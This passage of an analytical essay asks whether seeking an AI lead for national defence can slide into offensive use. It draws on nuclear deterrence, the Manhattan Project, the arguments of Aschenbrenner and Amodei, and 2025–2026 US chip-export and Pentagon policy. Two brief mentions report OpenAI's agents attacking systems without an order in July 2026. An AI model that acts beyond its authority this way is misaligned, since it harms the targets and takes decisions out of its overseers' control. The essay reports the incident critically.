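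If both sides had similar abilities, Fearon thinks the result might be mildly peaceful, because neither could be confident that its own systems would work. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful. They worry that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems had already been compromised, and that both sides might expect to win. Fearon's argument requires leaders to suspect that their networks are unreliable, but they would not suspect a successful secret intrusion.

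### Why a perfect shield can look like a threat

Nuclear deterrence works only while each side can retaliate, so military planners have long considered counterforce attacks, which use nuclear weapons to cripple the other side's nuclear forces first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that a gap in AI could put mutual deterrence at risk.

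Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive mainly by being hard to find. Some people fear that AI could combine faint signals from many sensors to track all these weapons at once. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, lists this ability among the "wonder weapons" people commonly imagine, along with a cyberattack that completely disarms an enemy. Others expect AI to make missile defense reliable.

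Even an imperfect missile shield works best for the side that attacks first, whatever its owner intends. This is true even though a shield seems to be the most defensive weapon a country could own, since it does nothing until someone else fires. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and its rival has a shield that stops 90 percent of them. If the country fires first, 10 get through. If the rival strikes first and destroys 90 of the warheads, the country has only 10 left to fire, and 1 gets through. The shield protects the rival much better against what is left of the arsenal after a first strike than against a full attack.

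A perfect missile shield would remove its owner's fear of retaliation even without a first strike. The other country would still have its weapons but could no longer use them to deter an attack. The owner might truthfully say that it only wanted to stop missiles, but the other country would have to rely on that remaining true under every later government.

### Fearon's case for countermeasures

Fearon thinks AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, is unlikely to bring this about. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point in the 1960s that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not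 been able to coerce it into giving up its own. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid a stronger opponent.

To escape this, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as intended, in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A very intelligent system might design a better plan, but Fearon does not see how it could reliably estimate the plan's chance of success. The defender can make the attack harder by adding decoys, and could put missile submarines in large lakes, beyond the reach of enemy anti-submarine forces. Edward Geist,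 an analyst Fearon cites, argues that combining all the sensor data may be computationally intractable, even with quantum computers.

A cyberattack on nuclear command systems looks cheaper, but its effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. States already keep parts of these systems disconnected from other networks and could do so more thoroughly. They could also protect radio orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold.

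Fearon expects a perfect missile defense to be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Attackers can use missiles that change course unpredictably and add decoys that cost far less than the missiles. A country can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, for example by smuggling small devices into its rival's territory, perhaps hidden among drugs, or by releasing underwater drones near a port. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defense and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

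Someone who believes in superintelligence can always answer that it would detect the smuggling too. Fearon concedes that he has no reply to some imagined powers, such as controlling the minds of a rival's generals. But he says that if we assume superintelligence could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would not make much sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much power. The rational response would be to stop all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. This is a good objection to advocates of racing who assume both that the technology would have nearly unlimited powers and that their own side would use them safely.

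His argument is weaker on timing. A country needs years to build submarines or redesign its command systems, but the advocates fear that AI could improve in months. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that had not adapted. He still doubts that leaders would often deliberately attempt one, because the plan would be untested and the consequences of failure enormous. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

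The countermeasures are also dangerous. Hidden bombs in foreign cities would preserve deterrence, but they could be stolen or go off by accident. Missiles that need no contact after launch are safe from hackers but cannot be recalled. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state losing ground might let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Several nations have given assurances against such automation, but it is not clear that every nuclear power would respect them.

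Even if Fearon is right that deterrence will survive, the leading country's search for protection could still make everyone less safe. A rival that expects better American submarine tracking or missile defense has to prepare before it knows whether they will work. Fearon expects the rival's preparations to succeed, at a cost. That gives the leader reason to doubt that the search is worth it, but it gives the rival no reason to feel reassured.

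Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and by his argument they are much less protected. He expects AI to help armies take territory from non-nuclear opponents in some cases, as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Once several states have the technology, he guesses that it will favor the defense, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons make them easier to find and hit. The most dangerous time for a non-nuclear country would then be when its neighbor has the technology and it does not.

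### Routes to power that need no new weapon

The Center for a New American Security, a research organization in Washington, offers a framework in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for explaining how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. Considering losses as well as gains is useful because arguments for racing tend to assume that the country with the best AI will become stronger. Other writers describe several ways this could happen, and some ways it might not.

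Economic growth is the way to get ahead that takes the least from other countries. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage "without acting aggressively towards other countries". One argument is that AGI could make growth rates rise, which would widen the leader's economic lead. Suppose two economies of equal size follow the same path, but one starts two years later. If both grow by 10 percent a year, the leader stays 1.21 times as large. If growth instead rises from 10 percent in the first year to 20, 40, 80 and 160 percent in the next four, the leader is 1.3 times as large after two years and 4.7 times as large after five. The essay sets aside whether other countries would intervene to stop this.

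The research organization RAND calls a lasting lead of this kind a decisive economic advantage. It arises when a country uses capable AI widely and reinvests the gains, so that the gap keeps growing. Even without any act of aggression, a rival might reasonably fear what a country with an economy five times the size of its own could demand. Fearon's argument is reassuring for nuclear powers here, since a huge economy would not let a country invade them safely. But a country with a larger economy could still buy influence over trade and technology, and smaller countries would have fewer alternatives.

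Growth is more threatening when it goes into weapons. Fearon suspects that AI may matter most militarily to whoever first uses it to make arms production radically more efficient. This would take political and organizational skill as well as good models. Outsiders can often see new shipyards and missile plants, even if they can't inspect a model.

AI could also let a country act directly against its rival's society or technology. Fearon expects governments to use it for propaganda, but thinks this is more likely to spread distrust than to persuade whole populations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a country with a large enough lead could interfere with its rival's AI development and go on to build a decisive economic and military advantage. This would be the hardest of these routes to present as defensive, because although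 the leader might act for its own protection, to keep a hostile government from catching up, it would be attacking the rival's means of protecting itself.

Advanced AI could also weaken the country that builds it. Fearon worries about losing control of it and about individuals and small groups gaining access to biological and other weapons. A lead over China would not protect Americans from either danger, and the two governments have a common interest in preventing both. Bengio (2024), in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, warns that superintelligence could give an advantage to a few companies, countries or individuals at great cost to many others. A country could get ahead of its rivals while most of its citizens lose power to whoever controls the system.

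### Protection without winning

Many of the protective measures in these arguments do not require a country to be first. It can repair its software with a model nearly as good as the best, and it can keep its nuclear forces hidden without using AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a policy on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They present this as an alternative to winning the race, and it does not require limits on the pace of AI.

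Resilience measures, such as a spare data center or a backup communications link, are about as close as a country can get to protection that threatens nobody. The other half of the strategy, countering a rival's AI-enabled drones or missiles, is harder to keep harmless. A country may need to jam or destroy these weapons, which the rival may have bought for its own defense. A lead in AI could help with this work, particularly in cyber security, where being months behind may leave a country exposed to attacks it cannot yet detect. That risk is a reason to stay close to the frontier and make repairs quickly, but a much weaker reason to seek a lead so large that nobody else can retaliate.

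## How can a defensive aim turn into offensive use?

A government can seek a lead purely for protection and still end up using it to attack or coerce others. Nobody needs to have lied about the original aim. It can happen in at least five ways:

1. A temporary lead tempts its holder to act before it closes. A government that expects a rival to catch up knows that its demands will be harder to enforce next year. It may make them now, or launch a preventive attack, meaning an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.
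2. Denying a technology to others requires coercion. Some states will agree not to build it. Those that refuse will carry on unless somebody cuts off their supplies, sabotages their work or threatens them.
3. Organizations built for one threat find another. A large project acquires staff, money and officials whose reputations depend on it. If the threat disappears, they have reasons to look for another use for their work.
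4. The people who decide on use are not those who justified the project. Scientists may build a weapon as a deterrent and then hand it to officials who never shared that aim.
5. "Defense" widens. A government begins by protecting its territory. It then concludes that it will never be safe while a hostile government stays in power, and comes to regard changing that government as self-defense.

People most often cite the atomic bomb as the example, saying that the United States built it to deter Hitler but used it to destroy two Japanese cities. That account is only partly right, though all five mechanisms have some bearing on what happened.

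### The fear of a German bomb

In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a bomb made from a rare form of uranium might be practical. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* put the amount needed at about a pound, which was far too low, and urged the British government to start production quickly. The two men had no information that Germany was working on such a bomb, but the theory was already in print, and a German plant for separating the uranium might be too small to notice. No shelter could protect large numbers of people, so they thought the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a British one. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so Britain would start too late if it waited for proof of a German bomb.

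Frisch and Peierls made a defensive case for the atomic bomb. They wanted Britain to build it even if Britain never meant to attack with it, and thought the likely civilian deaths might make it unsuitable for British use. But they also saw how it could help an attacker. They expected radiation to keep both armies out of the bombed area for days, which would give the advantage to the side that best judged when to go back in, probably the aggressor.

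Albert Einstein had written to President Franklin Roosevelt the previous August, before the war began. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, asked the government to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help pay for faster experiments, which was much less than a bomb program. His evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments. Einstein did not discuss what the United States should do with a bomb. Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, replied in October that he had set up a board to investigate, with members from the army and the navy.

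Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who later worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, reasoned much as Frisch and Peierls had. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalled convincing himself that only the threat of retaliation would stop Germany from using a bomb. He never imagined that the Allies would drop theirs, even on Germany.

Many of his colleagues did imagine it. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the target?*, interviewed several surviving scientists. Hans Bethe, who had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, had both assumed until the German surrender that Germany would be the target. All of them feared a German bomb, but some wanted only to deter Germany and others expected to bomb it.

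### What did the government want?

Fear of Germany gave the bomb project its urgency, as Makhijani says, but officials were also interested from early on in what the bomb could do for the American side. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told the president that it would be very serious if the enemy got the bomb first, and also that using it successfully might decide the war.

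Bush was also present on May 5, 1943, when the small committee overseeing the project discussed where to use the first bomb. According to the Military Policy Committee's *Minutes of Meetings*, the members generally favored a concentration of the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbor in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo, but others wanted a target in deep water, so that nobody could easily salvage a bomb that failed to explode. The committee preferred to target the Japanese rather than the Germans because the Japanese were less likely to learn from an unexploded bomb.

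Two years later General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". If he was right, the target never shifted from Germany to Japan, and the scientists had misunderstood the project's purpose. Bethe told Makhijani that the 1943 discussion amazed him.

The evidence for "always" is suggestive but weak. Makhijani himself considers the 1943 discussion speculative, since nobody then knew when the bomb would be ready or whether Truk would still matter. Later that year the head of the project's ordnance group chose the B-29 to carry the bomb. The official historians inferred that Japan was already the target, because the air force never intended to use that plane in Europe. But the commander of the Army Air Forces also insisted on an American-made aircraft, which is enough to explain why the B-29 was preferred to the British Lancaster. Groves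 wrote "always" two weeks before Germany surrendered, when Japan was the only target left.

The best evidence may be the lack of planning to use the bomb against Germany. In August 1943 the committee thought a bomb might be available by the fall of 1944 or the start of 1945, in time for use there. Makhijani found no sign that anyone prepared for this, although the Allies expected heavy losses in Europe. Officials seem to have meant from early on to use the bomb to win the war, and to have leaned toward Japan without ever formally choosing between the two enemies. Their fear of German science helped push the bomb toward Japan, which had no comparable program.

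In September 1944, meeting at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill named Japan in writing as a possible target. According to the official text, which Churchill later supplied to Washington in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, once a bomb was ready the Allies "might perhaps, after mature consideration" use it against the Japanese, and should warn them that more would follow until they surrendered.

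The two leaders were much firmer about keeping control. They rejected the suggestion to tell the world about the project and seek an international agreement. They also agreed that their countries would keep developing atomic energy together after Japan's defeat, for military and commercial purposes. The Nuclear Museum's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* describes this as an attempt to keep nuclear weapons in American and British hands. So the two governments had postwar plans for the technology before anyone had established that Germany had no bomb.

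### When the German threat disappeared

Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found that the German bomb program had made almost no progress. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed, which Makhijani attributes largely to momentum. The project had at times used more top-priority ratings for scarce supplies than all other programs combined, and members of Congress were asking what the money was for. A War Department official remarked that if the bomb worked there would be no investigation, and if it failed Congress would never investigate anything else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, similarly warned Roosevelt about the consequences of failure.

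However, the United States was still fighting Japan, and its leaders wanted to avoid an invasion. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they considered a blockade too slow and thought few Japanese leaders would give in after a demonstration. Even a government with no bureaucratic pride at stake might have finished the bomb. The Alsos finding shows at most that the project could continue without the fear that had started it.

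Rotblat left the Manhattan Project before Christmas 1944. In March of that year, Groves had shocked him at a dinner by saying, as Rotblat remembered it, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were doing most of the fighting against Hitler. This is one man's memory of a conversation, published 41 years later, so it is better evidence of Groves's views than of government policy. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) also cautions, in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, that the usual account, in which Rotblat left purely on principle, is too simple.

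Few others asked whether they should stop, although according to CERN Courier it was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Rotblat thought many stayed out of curiosity to see whether their calculations were right. He also thought most were happy to let others decide what to do with the result. Groves made this easier by keeping scientists out of discussions about using the bomb. When Rotblat announced he was leaving, he was not free to tell his colleagues why.

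### Who decided to use it?

In May 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy, discussed over lunch whether to demonstrate the bomb harmlessly. According to Atomic Archive, the physicist Ernest Lawrence had suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Others objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its power to shock. The committee recommended using the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Byrnes, who had worried about the political consequences of failure, represented President Harry Truman on the committee and argued for using the bomb quickly.

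Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory then tried to change the policy. According to Atomic Archive, a group led by the physicist James Franck, which included Seaborg and Leo Szilard, called for international control of atomic energy. Their Franck Report argued for a public demonstration of the bomb first, because a surprise attack would destroy trust and make an arms race inevitable. The group was responding to a briefing on the committee's conclusions, so the recommendation it opposed had already been made. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki three days later.

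Many of the scientists who had given the defensive reason for building the bomb therefore had little say over its use. But Lawrence and other leading scientists advised the committee, so the split was not simply between scientists and politicians. Groves, who was in charge of building the bomb, also chaired the group that selected the targets, according to OSTI, an office of the U.S. Department of Energy.

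By 1945, American aims in using the bomb had also widened well beyond protection from invasion. In 1943 the committee had discussed using it on a fleet at anchor, but two years later planners were choosing among cities. They wanted the greatest psychological effect on Japan and a first use "sufficiently spectacular" for the world to recognize the weapon's importance. The Nuclear Museum connects the second aim with a wish to display American power to the Soviet Union. American leaders were also reluctant to soften their demand for unconditional surrender, so Japan's government could not stop fighting and stay in power on its own terms.

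Japan started its war with the United States by attacking Pearl Harbor, so the United States was not the aggressor. Its use of the bomb was offensive in a narrower sense, because it had built the bomb partly for fear of another country's and then dropped it first, on cities, in a country that had none. Supporters of the decision can reasonably say that ending the war quickly was a legitimate aim, but it was a different aim from deterring Germany.

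### The monopoly that did not lead to war

The American atomic monopoly suggests that temporary leads do not reliably produce preventive wars. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The members of the Interim Committee already recognized that another country, presumably the Soviet Union, would eventually build one, but the United States did not attack. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States supplied the city by air and sent B-29s to Britain as a signal, but it did not use the bomb.

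The United States did not force the Soviet Union to give up its nuclear program. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and punish violators, and no country could veto the penalties. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the United States accepted the refusal in practice. This restraint kept the peace between them, but the Soviets had the bomb by 1949.

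How reassuring this is depends on why the Americans held back. As late as 1947 they had only about a dozen bombs, too few to disarm the Soviet Union, whose army could have responded by advancing into Western Europe. If that was the main reason, we can learn little from this case about a state with a decisive strategic advantage, which by definition would not have to fear such a response. But if American leaders and voters were unwilling to start a war against a country that had not attacked them, similar scruples might restrain a state that leads in AI in the future. Both reasons probably mattered, and we cannot tell from a single case how much each contributed.

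### How far does the comparison reach?

AI differs from the atomic bomb in two ways that should make offensive use less likely. The bomb had no use except as a weapon, so officials who had spent heavily on it had a strong motive to show that it worked. A company that builds a powerful AI model can justify the expense by selling it to hospitals and software firms. Truman was also deciding how to end a war. The United States and China are at peace, so an American president who used AI to disarm China would have to start a conflict.

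Other differences between AI and the atomic bomb are less comforting. Because one model can do so many things, there may never be a single decision like the one to bomb Hiroshima. An agency could protect its own networks at first, then watch a rival's, and later disable them, with each step looking like a small extension of the last. Unlike a bomb, AI agents might also attack without an order, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

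The Alsos mission found in 1944 that Germany barely had an atomic bomb program. China's AI industry is real and only months behind America's, so the US government is unlikely to learn that it has nothing to fear, as it did then. It may still overestimate how hard China is trying to build AGI, but that mistake would be harder to discover and easier for the people running a large program to ignore.

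AI developers today also know much more about the uses of their work than Los Alamos staff did. They release products to the public and can argue openly about military contracts. This might change if a state races to superintelligence, because Katzke and Futerman expect that it would have to work quickly and in secret, without consulting the public. Its researchers could then be as badly informed as Bethe was, and a few officials would again decide what to do with the result.

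### The coercive step in a nonproliferation regime

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects China and other rivals to accept his nonproliferation deal because they will know they have lost the race. But he models the deal on the nuclear regime, which he says ultimately depended on American military power.

Aschenbrenner does not say what happens to a state that refuses the offer. Suppose China refuses and keeps its data centers running. He believes superintelligence could produce new weapons of mass destruction that even rogue states and terrorists could afford. If he is right, one holdout could endanger everyone, and the United States would have to stop it, perhaps first by blocking imports of chips and electrical equipment, then by sabotage, and as a last resort by bombing. The promise not to interfere in other countries' affairs could not cover the activity the regime exists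 to prevent.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built bombs. The United States has used sanctions, threats and sabotage against some nuclear programs, but it has tolerated all four countries' arsenals. This was an acceptable risk because a small arsenal may protect a country but will not let it dominate the world. If superintelligence could make a country dominant, tolerating a country that refused to accept limits on the technology would be much more dangerous.

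A deeper problem with Aschenbrenner's precedent is that the Soviet Union helped write the nuclear treaty and kept thousands of weapons under it. The superpowers cooperated to limit the number of nuclear states while each could still destroy the other. Under his AI regime, one superpower would instead set terms for its main rival after taking away the rival's ability to resist.

The coercion might still be justified, since stopping a reckless project would protect other countries as well as the United States. Force might also be unnecessary if the American lead were so obvious that refusal was hopeless. But China would have to believe this before seeing the lead in action, and Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for first strikes while the outcome is undecided. A government that thinks it can still catch up, or prevent its rival from winning, will see the offer as an ultimatum.

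### Amodei's line between home and abroad

Amodei worries more than most advocates of an AI lead about what democracies might do with one. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists the actors he fears might use AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second. He compares an armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

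His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applies it to four uses:

| Use of AI | His position |
|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of a country's own people | Never legitimate; he would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment |
| Mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people | Never legitimate |
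| Fully autonomous weapons | Sometimes legitimate for defending democracies, but only with great caution and safeguards |
| AI advice on strategy | Sometimes legitimate, with close scrutiny |

His main fear about the weapons is that a few people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else to obey orders. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee such systems directly.

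He accepts much more abroad, where he wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He thinks a democratic coalition with the best AI could defend itself, contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Among the AI arguments, this is the clearest case of defense widening from protecting territory to acting against other countries' governments. He also raises, as a possible view, the stronger position that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after industrialization. He does not propose to overthrow anyone.

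He gives several reasons for going so far. He doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with far better AI, which might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or blind the satellites that warn of an attack. Even if deterrence held, an aggressor might use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country so gradually that a nuclear response would never make sense. He argues that only comparably powerful AI could counter such tools, and that AI that improves itself might keep widening the leader's advantage. He also thinks a stable balance between blocs would leave people trapped inside the autocratic ones, with no AI of their own to resist with.

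The last reason, the freedom of other countries' citizens, may be a good reason to oppose autocracy, but it does not make that opposition self-defense. A government can repress its own citizens without threatening its neighbors. Amodei could answer that a repressive state with a runaway lead would be free to become aggressive abroad later. That risk is a reason to deny it such a lead, and perhaps to prepare countermeasures, but it is a much weaker reason to undermine the state from within before it has threatened anyone.

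Amodei's wish to interfere in China also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's offer to reassure it by promising noninterference. China's leaders would have to take both ideas seriously, since each has influential supporters and a future American government could choose either. For a party whose first concern is staying in power, a rival that intends to weaken it from the inside is a threat even without an invasion.

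It is also unclear which methods he would allow. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* interprets him as approving the use abroad of tools he rejects at home, which goes further than what he wrote. He calls for an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and suggests that mass propaganda and large-scale surveillance with powerful AI could sometimes be crimes against humanity. If the taboo also protects foreigners, intelligence services would lose two of the most obvious ways to weaken an autocracy from within. If it does not, he is asking other countries to accept a rule that binds them more than it binds the democracies.

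A rule based on borders is also hard to enforce once the tools exist. Katzke and Futerman argue that any system able to give a state a decisive advantage over others would also give the people controlling it unprecedented power at home. Amodei wants legal limits and oversight because of this danger, but he admits that some democratic safeguards are already eroding. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and that Claude was running on classified networks through partners including Palantir, whose products American immigration authorities use to track down migrants. The Decoder acknowledges that this does not clearly break Amodei's rules. But a company that supplies a government for defense against foreign autocracies has limited control over what else the government does.

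*All Watched Over*, a July 2026 Windows on Theory post answering Amodei's essays, questions the plan's order of events. It argues that America has lasted because its institutions check one another, whatever the quality of its presidents, and that developers should distribute the power of AI from the start. Revolutions that use violence to win freedom often end in new dictatorships, and a democracy that first concentrates AI's power to defeat its enemies may likewise find that it cannot disperse that power afterward. Amodei would presumably answer that a democracy that disperses it too early might lose to a state that never intends to. He may be right about that risk, but the people holding the concentrated power would judge when it had passed.

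## What do American policies and statements show about motive?

Only a government can carry out the strategies that Aschenbrenner and Amodei recommend. Since 2024 the American government has produced a long public record on AI in speeches, orders, export licenses, contracts and budget requests. Much of it concerns staying ahead of China, but officials have been less clear about why they want to be ahead, or by how much.

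### From a proposed Manhattan Project to a "Super Intelligence Force"

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the most explicit call for a race, proposing a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). But the commission only advises Congress. The government has not announced such a program, and private companies still lead AGI development.

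The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 carries more weight because it is official policy. It was titled *Winning the Race* and described the United States as competing for global dominance in AI. "Dominance" here is partly commercial, since the plan argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and benefit economically and militarily. The United States could achieve that by outselling China, without being able to disarm it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes American strategy in darker terms, as a "wartime footing" in pursuit of permanent dominance. The article bases this on export controls and heavy investment, but a government that only feared China might adopt the same measures.

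In September 2026, while rejecting calls to regulate AI, Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins. He did not explain what winning would mean. On September 29 he signed a White House accord with executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on models, but it is voluntary and seems to have no legal force. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes the companies' promise to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording covers accidents like the attacks by OpenAI's agents in July, but not hacking that a government orders. The accord is evidence of some concern about safety, but we can infer little from it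 about what the United States wants from China.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Official statements about leading in "Super Intelligence" may now refer to ordinary chatbots, so they are not evidence that the government is pursuing superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it alongside officials responsible for defense technology, consumer protection and the federal workforce. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to examine risks and opportunities and recommend government action. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not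 being first is high." That is one of the clearest defensive statements in the record, although he could have meant the risk of a Chinese attack, lost markets or both.

In November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle" AI. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he also said that "we have to be very careful" with its bad elements. He met Chinese President Xi Jinping the same day, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", a limit whose scope depends heavily on which actions count as major.

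### Selling chips to the rival

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 to hold back its AI development and its military. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains. Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers or reduce the supply available to Americans. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

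By May 2026, BIS had approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent received permission to buy 150,000. More than a year earlier, the Pentagon had put Tencent on its list of companies accused of aiding China's military. It added three other approved buyers, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, in June. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

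Far fewer chips reached China. The House records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped", and deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending October 25, but announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The Chinese government held up some of the chips that Washington was willing to sell, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China.

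Washington also tightened its own policy in November with a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centers in third countries to rent the computing power of chips they cannot import. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The announcement by BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS belongs to the Commerce Department. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

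The approval of hundreds of thousands of H200 chips for sale to China is easier to explain by a wish to lead the world market than by a fear of imminent Chinese domination. Officials who believed that a short lead in AI would soon decide who dominates the world would have a strong reason not to supply their main rival. They could reply that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips and that the administration never allowed sales of the generation in between, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Selling older chips might also keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. But these chips can still run and train capable models, and much of America's lead rests on its advantage in computing power.

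### What the Pentagon buys

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By the end of August 2026, the Pentagon's AI portal offered ChatGPT and Grok as well as Google's Gemini. In September 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

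Outsiders can infer little about motive from these purchases. The same model could help an officer order spare parts or choose targets, and the public cannot see how often it does either. Even the contracts are hard to obtain; The Intercept sued to get the records that Biddle (2026) used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far more difficult without Anthropic's Mythos model. Current and former officials said that Mythos was also being tested to see whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks. Patching flaws protects the United States, while breaking into foreign networks threatens other countries, though an agency might do so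 for different purposes, such as reading an enemy's plans or shutting down its power stations.

In its 2027 budget request, the administration asked for far more money for weapons, including nearly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drones and other autonomous systems, and $17 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield. Both were part of a $350 billion bill that analysts expected to fail after Democrats won the House and Senate in November, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The request still shows what the administration wanted, even if Congress never provides the money.

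None of this spending requires the United States to reach AGI first. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, the military needs tested models built into working systems rather than the newest models, and certifying a vendor and its model can take more than a year. If that is right, the Pentagon's large AI purchases don't necessarily mean it is racing to AGI.

### The dispute over excluded uses

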